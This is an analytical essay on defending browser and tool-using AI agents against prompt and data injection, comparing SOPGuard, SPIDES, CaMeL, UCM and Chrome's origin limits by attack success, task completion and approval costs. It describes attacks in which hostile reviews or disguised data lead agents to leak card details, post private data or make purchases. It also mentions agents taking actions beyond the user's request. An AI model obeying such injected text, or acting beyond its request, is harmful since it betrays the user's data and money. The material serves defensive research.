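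An attacker can mislead an agent with false information even where injected instructions fail. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that disguise an outsider's text as trustworthy data, such as a comment that seems to come from a project's maintainer. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on the attacker's false information. Against leading defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while injected data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems the researchers reported in the companies' agents. Separating models does not fully solve this either, as the false email address in the meeting notes showed.

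GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, but it was one of the two models that failed in every undefended run against Hossen's attacks, which were not especially elaborate. Even for a recent model, then, a perfect score on one set of attacks is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

### A coarser timer or a spam filter

Chrome's engineers stopped relying on coarser timers because attackers could repeat the leaking step until they had a clear signal. Repetition may also defeat a defence that relies on a low attack success rate. An attacker can post text where a thousand agents will read it, and each reading is another attempt. At Opus 5's single-attempt attack success rate of 0.2%, about two of those thousand attempts would succeed.

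An attacker can also open an account with the same agent her victims use, try different wordings in private and publish the one that works. She may not need the same model, since Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of the attacks in Gray Swan's contests also worked on other models. An average success rate over many attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well the one she chooses will work.

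Developers who accept the remaining risk can compare their defences to spam filters. Email providers let some spam through because stricter filters would also block wanted messages, and they update the filters as spammers change tactics. Developers can likewise retrain a model or update a classifier, whereas Google could not replace the processors in people's computers. Parker describes automated tests that generate hostile sites to find weaknesses in Chrome's agent, and updates that reach users quickly. PYMNTS describes the attack success rate of about 1% for Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem, much as an email provider might describe spam.

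But a person who receives spam can usually ignore it, whereas an agent that obeys an injection may send the money before anyone looks. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do, and a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Let *d* be the share of tasks lost to separation, *r* the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, *s* the chance that the attack succeeds, and *H* the harm it does, measured in completed tasks. If separation stopped every attack, it would be worth the lost tasks when

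*r* × *s* × *H* > *d*.

GPT-5.5 completed about 21 fewer of every 100 AgentDojo tasks under multi-CaMeL, so *d* is roughly 0.2. Suppose one task in a thousand meets an attack (*r* = 0.001) and a completed task is worth a dollar to the user. If *s* is 0.2%, a successful attack would have to cost the user more than $100,000 to justify separation. If *s* is 30%, as in the strongest test of the Sanitizer, the threshold falls to about $670. This value of *r* is a guess, and it would probably rise if attackers found that a popular agent was easy to exploit. The conclusion depends largely on whether a developer believes the published rates or the adaptive ones.

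For an agent that compares laptops without access to private accounts, a shared context seems reasonable even at the higher rate, because a successful attack can do little more than spoil the comparison. The timer is a closer parallel for an agent that reads strangers' text while signed in to the user's email and bank, because an attacker can choose a victim with something worth stealing and needs to succeed only once. Even then, developers have a reason to hesitate that Google did not, because Google could replace its timers with a sound defence that used about a tenth more memory, while some of the strongest models still complete about a fifth fewer tasks under CaMeL's separation.

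## The case for controlling data flows instead of separating websites

Some researchers agree that a host should enforce limits outside the model, but think websites are the wrong things to keep apart. An agent has to carry data between sites to do its job, and a single site often holds private data beside text that strangers wrote. These researchers think many of the drawbacks of separation come from putting the boundary in the wrong place. A host that tracked each piece of data could let a harmless item, such as a price, go wherever the user needs it. It would intervene only when private data might reach the wrong recipient, or when a stranger's text might influence an important action.

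Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning described its mathematics in 1976. CaMeL applies it to agents whose tools each do one specific thing, such as sending an email. It is harder to apply to browsers because a web page arrives with little except its address to show where its contents came from, while a tool that fetches emails can report who sent each one. An agent's browser tools are also general, so the same click command might follow a link or delete an account.

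### One page with three kinds of content

Suppose the user has an account with the second laptop shop. Its page shows the laptop's price, the hostile review and her saved card. The agent can safely read the price and copy it anywhere. The review is already public, so the agent can repeat it to anyone, but should not let it influence a purchase. The card details are genuine, but only the user and the shop should have them.

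All three come from the same origin, so an origin-based rule must treat them alike. If the host trusts the page, the review can make the agent buy something. If the host distrusts the page, it must ask the user before every important action there. If it treats the page as private, it must ask before the agent copies the price into her notes.

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that enforcing the same-origin policy on agents is neither sufficient nor necessary for protecting users. They illustrate both points with websites they built for testing. In one attack, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile. The address never leaves the site, so an origin check allows the copying. In one harmless task, the agent checks a discount on a speaker by looking up its regular price on another site. This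 requires carrying the product's name to the other site, so an origin check interrupts the user.

Even the code on a single site can come from several parties. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. A site's main program, its advertising code and its analytics scripts all run under one origin, so a tool's origin does not show which of them supplied it.

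### Chrome limits the agent to relevant sites

Google still controls access by website, but it chooses which websites to allow for each task. In December 2025 Parker described Agent Origin Sets, a design for Chrome's agent that gives each session a list of read-only origins and a list of read-writable ones. The agent may read pages from both, but it may click and type only on the read-writable origins. Data it reads can be sent only to read-writable origins.

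The planning model proposes origins for the lists, and a "gating function", which receives no untrusted web content, decides whether to add them by checking their relevance to the user's task. Chrome repeats the check when the agent tries to open a new site or a page redirects to one. A hijacked model could also leak data by writing it into a web address it makes up, so Chrome restricts such addresses to known public ones.

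For the laptop errand, the three shops could be read-only and the notes service read-writable. The agent could then collect the prices and save them without asking. The hostile review could still cause the model to try to paste the user's notes into the shop's question form, but Chrome would not let the agent type there.

The protection weakens if the user also wants the agent to buy the laptop, because the second shop must then be read-writable, and the agent can also use its question form. The review, the saved card and the checkout button are all on an approved site, so Chrome must rely on its other defences, such as the separate model that reviews each action and the confirmation before a payment.

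Chrome also hides frames from the model if their origins are not on the list, which should remove many advertisements. But Iqbal points out that this check does not catch an advertisement that a third party's script has written directly into the shop's page. On the real pages he studied, attributing elements by origin missed about nine in ten of the third-party elements that could take text or submit a form.

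Parker acknowledged that Chrome had started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, but he did not explain how that version treated sites the agent only needed to read. If it put the shops in the read-writable set, the question form would have been open to the attack from the start. Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tuning them, much as it had first tested Site Isolation on small groups.

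### SOPGuard asks when data changes sites

Wang and colleagues tried to restore the same-origin policy for agents. They first built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often agents break it. In each test, an agent handles private data on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy, and then visits a second site, such as Reddit or GitHub, where an attacker has planted instructions to post that data. The benchmark covers ten kinds of private site and five kinds of destination. The sites are mostly synthetic so that no real data is at risk.

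None of the five browsers tested was safe. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running GPT-5.4, handwritten attacks on Reddit pages succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on where the data came from. When another model refined the attacks using feedback, they succeeded in 31% to 73%. In the test of accidental leaks, the agent summarised a page that showed a private page in a frame, and it included the private data every time.

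Wang and colleagues then added a defence to BrowserOS, called SOPGuard. It works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label giving the page's origin.
2. When the model writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it drew on. The new text receives the labels of all those items.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
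4. If any label differs, SOPGuard shows the user a message naming the origins and waits for her to approve or deny the action.

SOPGuard reduced violations in the benchmark to zero, for both attacks and accidental leaks. It increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79% and showed no statistically significant loss of usefulness on four sets of tasks. However, the undefended browser failed most tasks in some sets, and each comparison used only five runs, so the tests could have missed a small loss. SOPGuard also adds to the cost of running the model because it queries the model about the sources of new text.

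The weakest part of the design is asking the model which sites a new text came from. SOPGuard could avoid this by labelling every new text with every site the agent had visited, but it would interrupt the user constantly. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, the model's labels overlapped with the correct ones by at least 95.5% on average, even after the agent had read pages from ten origins. But the model may have just read the attacker's text. When the injected text in a further test also tried to convince the model that the stolen data came from the destination page, a few more attacks succeeded, although the attacker needed many more attempts to find wording that worked.

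In the laptop errand, SOPGuard would stop the agent before it pasted the user's notes into the shop's form. It would also stop the agent before it saved the shops' prices in her notes, even though she had asked for this. If the review contained an instruction to order a more expensive laptop with her saved card, SOPGuard would not stop the order, because no data would move between sites.

### How SPIDES labels and hides parts of a page

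SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues, labels parts of a page instead of the whole page. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators she trusts, and those operators add labels to their pages. Each label has two parts. One records whether the operator can vouch for the content, and the other records who may receive it. The second laptop shop would label its page like this:

| Part of the page | Can the shop vouch for it? | Who may receive it |
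|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | Anyone |
| Review | No | Anyone |
| Saved card | Yes | The user and the shop |

The operator could cover the whole review section with one label, because an element without a label takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it. If no containing element has a label, SPIDES treats the content as trusted and public.

SPIDES also keeps a label for the model's context. At the start of a task, the context contains only trusted, public text. Before SPIDES shows the model a page, it substitutes a placeholder such as `[var_2]` for each part that would make the context less trusted or restrict who may receive it. On the shop's page, the model would see the price but only placeholders for the review and the card, so the hostile instruction would not reach the model.

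The model can use hidden content in three ways:

- It can put a placeholder into an action. To pay, for example, it can tell SPIDES to type the hidden card number into the shop's payment form, and SPIDES fills in the number.
- It can send the content to a quarantined model, as in the dual-model pattern, and ask a question about it. The answer is hidden too, but SPIDES can show it to the user.
- It can reveal the content to itself. SPIDES then changes the context's label to match, and the label can only become stricter for the rest of the task.

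Revealing content to the model solves a problem that CaMeL has with requests such as "Do what Anna asks in her last email", because the agent can read the email before deciding what to do. From then on, SPIDES assumes that the email may have influenced everything the model writes, so it checks the agent's actions much more strictly.

### The two rules SPIDES checks before an action

SPIDES has two rules. The trusted-action rule holds if neither the context nor the data used in the action contains anything untrusted. The permitted-flow rule holds if the destination site is allowed to receive everything in the context and in the data. The rules that apply depend on the action:

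| Action | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Reading a page | Nothing |
| Filling in a field without submitting it | Either rule |
| Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a site the user trusts | The trusted-action rule |
| Doing the same on any other site | Either rule |
| Running arbitrary code in the browser | The agent may not do this by itself |

If an action fails the check, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

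SPIDES applies stricter rules to sites the user trusts because it assumes she has accounts only there. A click on one of those sites might spend her money or change her settings. SPIDES can't easily detect which clicks are important, or even whether she is signed in, so it treats every click there as important.

In the basic laptop errand, SPIDES would not need to ask the user anything. The agent can copy the prices into her notes, even though they come from other sites, because the prices are trusted and public and the reviews stay hidden. If she also wanted the agent to save the name of the laptop with the best reviews, the agent would probably have to reveal the quarantined model's answer. That would make the agent's context untrusted, so SPIDES would ask her before the agent clicked "Save" in the notes service, and would keep asking about clicks on trusted sites until the task ended.

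Suppose the agent reveals the hostile review itself, and the review tells it to post the user's card details in the shop's public question form. SPIDES lets the agent type the card details into the form, because the shop is allowed to have them, but stops it from submitting the form, because the context is untrusted. It stopped the attack on the recovery email address in the same way, when the agent tried to save the public profile.

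This works only if filling in a field does nothing important until someone submits the form. Many websites now save text as the user types. If the question form published each change immediately, the card details would be public before SPIDES checked the next click.

The either-or rule also allows some leaks when no attacker is involved. If the context contains only trusted text, SPIDES lets the agent enter private data into a field on any site, because the agent presumably has a good reason. An agent could mistakenly paste the user's card number into her notes without any prompt, whereas SOPGuard would prompt her first. SOPGuard is the cruder design, but it may protect users better against accidental leaks between sites.

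### A test with a worst-case attacker

Existing benchmarks did not label each part of a page, so Zverev and colleagues built their own, MicroNet. It has 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, and the user trusts 16 of them. It includes 56 legitimate tasks, 22 of which require the agent to move data between origins, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are attempts to steal private data, and the other half are attempts to make the agent do something harmful. The attacker might run a website, post on someone else's, or control a frame such as an advertisement.

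Earlier tests of agent defences often used weak attacks with fixed wording. MicroNet avoids this problem in its 50 attacks that use injected instructions. If the attacker's instruction reaches the main model, the test replaces the model's next actions with the ones the attacker wants, so a defence cannot do well merely because the model resisted the attack. In the other six attacks, which give the agent false data, the models respond normally.

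No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models, while between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SOPGuard, because only 17 of the 56 attacks try to move private data between origins, which SOPGuard is designed to prevent, and most of the others fall outside its purpose. The test still shows that an origin check misses many kinds of harm, although a real attacker would often fail to persuade a recent model.

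The next table shows how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. The figures combine Zverev and colleagues' separate results for the 41 tasks in which the agent's actions do not depend on hidden data and the 15 in which they do. UCM is Untrusted Content Masking, an earlier defence by Nikolić and colleagues.

| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES | Change with SPIDES (percentage points) |
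|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 43% | 77% | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 56% | 82% | −7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 68% | 86% | −5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 58% | 69% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 49% | 67% | +9 |

SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more of them with SPIDES than without a defence, because Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked fewer of its responses. Some tasks came with documents containing login details or phishing messages, and the classifiers blocked the undefended model's responses to them. SPIDES hid this material from the main model, although the classifiers could still block the quarantined model when it read a phishing message.

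The gain is therefore weak evidence about information-flow control in general, and it would probably shrink if Anthropic made its classifiers less sensitive. Claude Opus 5 had the same problem. The other three models give a better estimate of SPIDES's effect on usefulness, which fell by 5 to 11 points in this test.

SPIDES also costs more to run. Zverev and colleagues estimate that model use cost $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, roughly double the $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. The estimates use the full price for all input, but providers usually charge less for recently processed text, so actual bills might be lower.

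### Hiding untrusted text without tracking it

UCM also hides the parts of a page that strangers wrote, using the same trust labels, but it does not track private data. Its quarantined model can return only a restricted value, such as a number or an item from a list, which the main model can then see. In the laptop errand, it could return a laptop's four-star rating but not the reviewers' complaints.

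This restriction made UCM less useful than SPIDES with every model. It also led to more calls to the quarantined model, because an agent that can't ask for a summary has to ask many narrow questions instead. UCM made an average of 8 to 34 of these calls per task, depending on the main model, whereas SPIDES made fewer than three. For three of the five models, UCM used more tokens than any other defence in the test.

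UCM stopped every attack that used injected instructions, but false data got past it in 43.3% to 63.3% of trials. Suppose a user asks for the laptop that will arrive first, and a review gives a false delivery date. The quarantined model returns the date in the correct format, and the main model acts on it. SPIDES would let the agent reveal the date but would ask the user before the agent placed the order.

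Zverev and colleagues also tested UCM+, a version of UCM whose quarantined model could write free text that stayed hidden from the main model. UCM+ blocked every attack but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model, because the main model had no way to reveal what it needed. The researchers had little reason to handicap the original UCM, since one of them co-wrote the paper that introduced it.

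### The approvals behind the results

SPIDES relied heavily on a simulated user to achieve these results. It needed an average of 1.84 approvals for each task it completed, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

Zverev and colleagues argue that this comparison favours SOPGuard, because SOPGuard asks for approval less often only by ignoring many dangerous actions. They ran another comparison in which every defence had to provide the same guarantees as SPIDES. SOPGuard, for example, had to ask before any important action if untrusted text was in the context. When the user would answer at most eight requests per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM with every model. This is good evidence that labelling parts of a page reduces the approvals needed for a given level of security, though it does not show that users would tolerate the number still needed.

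The simulated user also never made a mistake. It approved every request in the legitimate tasks and, in the attacks, refused every request that the attacker had influenced. Once an agent has revealed hostile text, SPIDES prevents harm only if the user refuses the harmful action. A real person who had approved the last 20 requests might approve the 21st without reading it, as Pirch and colleagues expect. The attack success rate of zero therefore depends partly on the assumption that users refuse every request an attacker has influenced.

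Hiding text still reduces how much depends on the user. In the basic laptop errand, the model never needs to read the review, so the user would see no hostile request that she could approve by mistake. But the more often an agent has to reveal strangers' text, the closer SPIDES comes to a system that asks the user about everything. In the MicroNet tests, agents revealed hidden content between one and three times per task on average.

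The benchmark, MicroNet, may also favour SPIDES, because SPIDES's developers designed the websites and attacks and supplied the correct labels. They have published the code, and MicroNet includes many tasks that move data between sites, which earlier benchmarks mostly lacked. But independent researchers have yet to show that SPIDES works as well on real websites, where some labels would be missing or wrong.

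### Who would label the web

SPIDES depends on labels that real websites do not have. Zverev and colleagues compare these labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers. They think most operators could add them without much extra work. A shop's developers usually know which part of a page holds reviews and which holds account details.

Iqbal doubts that websites would do this. He notes that they have been slow to adopt even established security features, and that a site's owner can't label everything in advance because other companies' scripts add and change parts of the page after it loads. He also reports that in the original tests of UCM, a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from zero to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on instructions to the model.

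SPIDES is especially vulnerable to missing labels. Suppose the second laptop shop adds none. If the user lists the shop as trusted, SPIDES treats the whole page as trusted and public, so the model reads the hostile review as if the shop had written it. If she leaves the shop off her list, SPIDES hides the entire page at first, including the price, and the agent has to reveal it before doing anything there. SPIDES also treats everything on the page as public and does not apply the trusted-action rule to clicks there. Under its rules, the review could then make the agent order a laptop with her saved card without her approval. The user is supposed to have accounts only on sites she has listed, but many people would struggle to name every site where they have one.

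A strong argument for SOPGuard is that it works on every existing website, because it needs only the address, which the browser already has. A developer could add it to a browser now and prevent many thefts of data between sites, with a small delay and few approvals. Site Isolation succeeded partly because Google could deploy it without waiting for websites to change. A less complete defence that works without site owners' help may prevent more harm than a better one that needs millions of them to cooperate.

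Iqbal's prototype, INTACT, is meant to get more detailed labels without that cooperation. It shows the model one part of a page at a time and records which script created or changed each part. Even when Iqbal told the model to obey injected instructions, only 12.8% of attacks got through INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The attacks that got through INTACT's planner could only produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT would not have needed consent for a third party's content in 979 of 1,091 legitimate tasks.

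INTACT's main drawback is that it increased the median time to plan a task from 2.5 seconds to 83. It also roughly doubled the median planning cost, but to less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel could reduce the planning time to about 12.5 seconds, though he has not built that version. The model also can't compare two prices on the same page, and INTACT would still treat the hostile review as the shop's own text.

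In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose an "agent sitemap" that lists the requests a browser can send to a site and what each one does, such as viewing a cart or placing an order. They would prefer site owners to publish the sitemaps, but company administrators or trusted volunteers could write policies too, as volunteers already maintain lists for ad blockers. Before a task begins, a model chooses the policies the task requires, such as permission to place one order for less than $50, and the user confirms them. A browser extension then blocks any request that the policies do not allow.

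This helps because the user makes her decision before the agent reads any hostile text. It also means the extension does not need to work out what a click means, because it checks the request that the click produces. Meng and colleagues report that models chose the right policies more than 94% of the time and that ceLLMate increased the time taken by 7.25% to 15%. For the laptop errand, ceLLMate could let the agent view the shops' pages and save a note but block the question form and the checkout.

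However, ceLLMate does not track whether a stranger's text influenced a request that the policy allows. If the user lets the agent buy one laptop for up to $800, the hostile review can still determine which laptop it buys. Someone also has to write the sitemaps and keep them up to date. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand that covered 51 functions of GitLab, a service for software developers. The agent gets no added protection where a sitemap is incomplete.

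Detailed labels are most realistic where one organisation controls both the agent and the websites. A company could label its own expense system and customer database, give its employees a ready-made list of trusted sites, and correct mistakes as it finds them. On the open web, a host could use labels where a site provides them and an origin check elsewhere. The host would still interrupt a user who saves a price from an unlabelled shop, but a shop that wanted agents to use its pages smoothly would have a reason to add labels.

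## Whether agents lose more than browsers did

People who disagree about separating sources inside agents usually disagree first about whether separation only adds overhead or also prevents some tasks. Chrome's isolation added overhead that engineers could reduce and most users would never notice, and users could still do almost everything they had done before. A separated agent, however, leaves some tasks unfinished. The measurements suggest that agents do lose more than browsers did, though part of the loss probably comes from designs that are still new.

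### The costs side by side

| Kind of cost | Chrome on desktop | SOPGuard | SPIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | 9–13% more memory | Extra model queries about the sources of new text | About twice the model cost | Nearly three times the tokens at the median |
| Delay | First content at most 2.25% later | 2–6% longer running time | One to three extra model calls per task, plus waits for approval | 105–165 seconds per task, compared with 13–15 for spotlighting |
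| Lost function | About 20 bug reports, most of them fixed | No significant loss | 5–11 points fewer tasks with three models | 29 points fewer tasks with GPT-4o, and 7–21 fewer with two newer models in the multi-agent version |
| User's attention | None | 0.22 approvals per completed task | 1.84 approvals per completed task | Depends on the security policies |
| Engineering | 450,000 lines over five years | A change to the browser | Labels from website operators | Tool descriptions and security policies |

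The first row compares memory with tokens. Chrome's extra memory, 75 MB for the median user, was in computers that people already owned, so it cost them nothing until the memory ran out. Somebody pays for an agent's tokens every time it runs. People may therefore feel differently about the same percentage increase in memory and in tokens.

The figures also come from different settings. Google compared groups of real users, while all the agent figures come from benchmarks, and in several cases a defence's developers also built the benchmark. Chrome's single-page tests poorly predicted what its users experienced, so the agent figures could also be much too high or much too low.

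Even the agent columns are hard to compare with each other, because CaMeL and SPIDES were tested on different tasks with different models. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark. MicroNet, which ran SPIDES and SOPGuard on the same tasks, is a partial exception.

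### Web pages already kept to the boundary

Chrome probably lost so little because Site Isolation enforced a rule that web pages already followed. The same-origin policy had long stopped a shop's script from reading a notes service in a frame, so no shop had built a page that needed to do this. Pages from different sites could send each other messages, but Reis and colleagues note that these exchanges were already mostly asynchronous (the sender did not wait for an immediate answer). Moving the pages into separate processes therefore changed little.

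The exceptions support this explanation. Google moved the boundary and accepted weaker security where pages did depend on crossing it, as with cooperating subdomains, mislabelled scripts and images from other sites.

Agent hosts have no comparable rule to enforce. A user who sends an agent to three laptop shops wants the prices collected in one place, and she may want a complaint on one shop's page to change what the agent does on another. A boundary between the shops would separate information that her task needs to combine.

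It is also hard to predict which crossings an agent will need. OpenClaw and similar agents use skills, which are written descriptions of how to achieve a goal. Pirch and colleagues explain that the model chooses the tools as it goes, though people often mistake a skill for a fixed sequence of steps. The same skill can lead to different tool calls with a different model or context.

Failures also matter more in a divided agent than in a divided browser. Under Site Isolation, a frame can crash while the page around it keeps working, and Reis and colleagues think users usually prefer this to losing the whole page. But if the model call that reads the second shop's page fails, the agent can no longer identify the cheapest laptop.

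### Where the unfinished tasks are

If this explanation is right, separation should do the most damage when an agent's actions depend on text that the defence hides. They do in 15 of MicroNet's 56 tasks, and Zverev and colleagues report the results for those 15 separately. The table shows two models that safety classifiers did not interfere with. The main model can reveal hidden text under SPIDES but not under UCM+.

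| Model | Do actions depend on hidden data? | No defence | UCM+ | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 100.0% | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No | 83.9% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 100.0% | 81.3% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 84.9% | 68.3% | 77.1% |

On the dependent tasks, UCM+ lost 19 to 28 points and SPIDES lost only 3 or 4. This supports the explanation, because the agents could finish nearly all of these tasks once they had a way across the boundary. However, SPIDES mostly replaced failed tasks with requests for approval.

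The other tasks fit less well. SPIDES lost 8 to 14 points on them, even though the agent could have chosen its actions without reading anything hidden. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the entire loss was on these tasks. Perhaps the models use placeholders poorly because they have had little practice with them. If so, better training or a better interface might recover much of the loss. But fifteen tasks is a small sample, and they were easy for the undefended models, so harder tasks of the same kind might show a larger loss.

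### Many tasks need only a few crossings

Supporters of separation can reply that the laptop errand is an unusually hard case. Many errands stay on one site, and others carry only one or two facts from one site to another. In MicroNet, 34 of the 56 tasks need no data to move between origins. The proportion may be higher in ordinary use, because MicroNet's developers deliberately included cross-origin tasks.

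When data has to cross, the amount may be very small. In MicroNet's speaker-discount task, only the product's name has to cross, and SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of 25 runs. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25, but over the whole benchmark it interrupted the user only about once every four or five completed tasks.

SOPGuard's overhead is therefore close to Chrome's, but only because it separates very little. The model still reads everything in one context, and more than half of MicroNet's worst-case attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. These results show that checking a few crossings can add little overhead, but they do not show whether the same is true of keeping sources in separate contexts.

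A boundary may also prevent actions that users don't want. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless actions outside the scope of the request at rates of up to 17.1%. If a benchmark counts only finished tasks, stopping these actions does not improve a defence's score.

Someone still has to decide which crossings to permit. One system in Rashidi's survey, PORTICO, grants a permission for a single subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends. This keeps each list of permissions short, but people are not very good at writing such rules. Another system, ShellSieve, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted crossings should fail more safely, because a forgotten entry leaves the user's task unfinished instead of letting an attack through.

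I expect a narrow agent, such as one that files expense claims, to need few enough crossings for a developer to list them all. Users can ask a general assistant for anything, so its developer would have to anticipate far more crossings.

### Developers who split contexts to get better results

Some developers split an agent's work across several contexts for reasons other than security. Their experience helps show whether the split itself makes an agent worse.

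Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates subagents, each with its own context, to investigate different parts of the question at the same time. The subagents send the lead agent a summary of what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. For example, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed to find them.

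This is good evidence that divided contexts need not make an agent worse, but weaker evidence that dividing them caused the improvement. According to Anthropic, a typical agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the divided system used nearly four times as many as an ordinary agent. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to using enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The models are also more than a year old.

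The same month, Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* argued against dividing work among agents. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, warned that subagents misunderstand their parts of a task even if each receives a copy of the original request, because earlier messages and tool results can change what the request means. Its first principle was that agents should share full records of their work instead of individual messages. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), jxnl.co's account of a session with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, compares the problem to a game of telephone.

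The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic also thought that multi-agent systems suited research better than most programming, and that they were a poor choice when all the agents needed the same context or depended heavily on each other. It had seen delegation fail, too. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 shortage in the car industry while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

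Yan (2026) revisited the question in April in *Multi-Agents*, reporting that Cognition now finds that a narrower class of these systems works. In these, several agents contribute ideas, but the changes still go through a single thread. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production Code Generation and Review at Scale* reports that Cognition's reviewing agent catches an average of two bugs per proposed set of code changes, and that 58% of these bugs are severe. These are the company's own results, and they don't show how many bugs a single agent would have caught.

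Cognition's newer arrangement, in which many agents may think but only one may act, looks similar to the separate reader and actor that Cheng and Tsao tested in OpenClaw. But Cognition's original principle would give the acting agent the full record, including any hostile text that another agent had read, while a security designer would give it as little as possible. Anthropic's subagents also return free text, and each may read many websites, so that system does not separate sources in the sense that matters here.

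This suggests that dividing the work lowers quality only slightly when the parts are independent. Most of the harm seems to come from restricting what information can pass between the parts, which a secure design has to do.

### What a finished task costs

A rough calculation can combine money, failures and attention. Suppose an undefended run costs $0.50 and succeeds 91% of the time, while a separated run costs $1.09 and succeeds 86% of the time. The success rates are GPT-5.6 Sol's on MicroNet without a defence and with SPIDES, respectively. The prices are assumptions, but they fall within Zverev and colleagues' estimated ranges.

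Suppose also that a finished task needs 1.84 approvals, SPIDES's average over five models, and that each takes the user 15 seconds. If her time is worth $30 an hour, an approval costs her 12.5 cents. If she repeats failed tasks until they succeed, each finished task costs:

- **Undefended:** $0.50 ÷ 0.91 = $0.55
- **Separated:** ($1.09 ÷ 0.86) + (1.84 × $0.125) = $1.27 + $0.23 = $1.50

Separation adds $0.95 to the cost of a finished task. About $0.65 of this is the higher price of each run, $0.23 is the user's extra time, and $0.07 comes from additional failures. A finished task takes about three minutes of her time with separation and just over one minute without it. Leaving aside the risk of attack, she would save time by giving a two-minute errand to the undefended agent, but not to the separated one.

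The result depends on what tokens cost and how long approvals take. This table shows the extra cost of separation per finished task under different assumptions:

| Token price | 5 seconds per approval | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the assumed price | $1.51 | $1.67 | $2.36 |
| Assumed price | $0.79 | $0.95 | $1.64 |
| A tenth of the assumed price | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.99 |

At the assumed token price, model use costs more than approvals unless an approval takes more than about 47 seconds. At a tenth of that price, the threshold falls to 5 seconds. Token prices have tended to fall while people's time has not become cheaper, so approval time will probably make up more of the total cost in future. Its share may already be larger than the example implies, because most tokens in every configuration that Zverev and colleagues tested were input, and providers discount some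 input tokens.

The calculation understates the cost of separation in one respect, because it assumes that the user notices every failure immediately and loses only the price of the run. If she has to find and correct the mistake, the five extra failures in every hundred runs would outweigh the extra model cost once each failure cost her about $12, or 24 minutes of her time. If a design failed on 20 more tasks in every hundred, as CaMeL's multi-agent version did with GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo, the failures would outweigh the model cost at six minutes each.

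### Which costs engineers could reduce

Chrome saved memory by sharing processes without mixing sites. Agents also have overheads that no task requires. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. Developers could separate the two without taking anything away from the user, and Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques would fix many such flaws.

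Agents can also avoid some delay by running calls that read different sources at the same time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, though its lead agent still had to wait for the slowest subagent in each group.

Many approvals also look unnecessary. Only about a quarter of MicroNet's tasks require the agent to act on hidden data, yet with SPIDES the agents revealed hidden content more than once per task on average, and each reveal can lead to further approvals. A model that worked better with placeholders would presumably reveal less. Zverev and colleagues add that SPIDES could request approval less often if it reliably detected whether the user was signed in, because a click on a shop's page cannot use her account before she logs in.

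Hosts could also replace some approvals with a way to undo mistakes. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed between two states of an agent's environment and can restore the earlier one within milliseconds. YoloFS similarly holds file changes in a staging area so that the user can correct them later, but neither system can take back an email or a payment that the agent has sent.

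These improvements would not help much with a request such as "Do what Anna asks in her last email", because the agent has to let the email influence its actions, which separation is meant to prevent. How much of the loss is unavoidable therefore depends on how often people make such requests. In MicroNet, 15 of the 56 tasks are of this kind, but that proportion reflects which tasks its designers chose to include. Developers of agent hosts could get a better estimate from their own users' requests.

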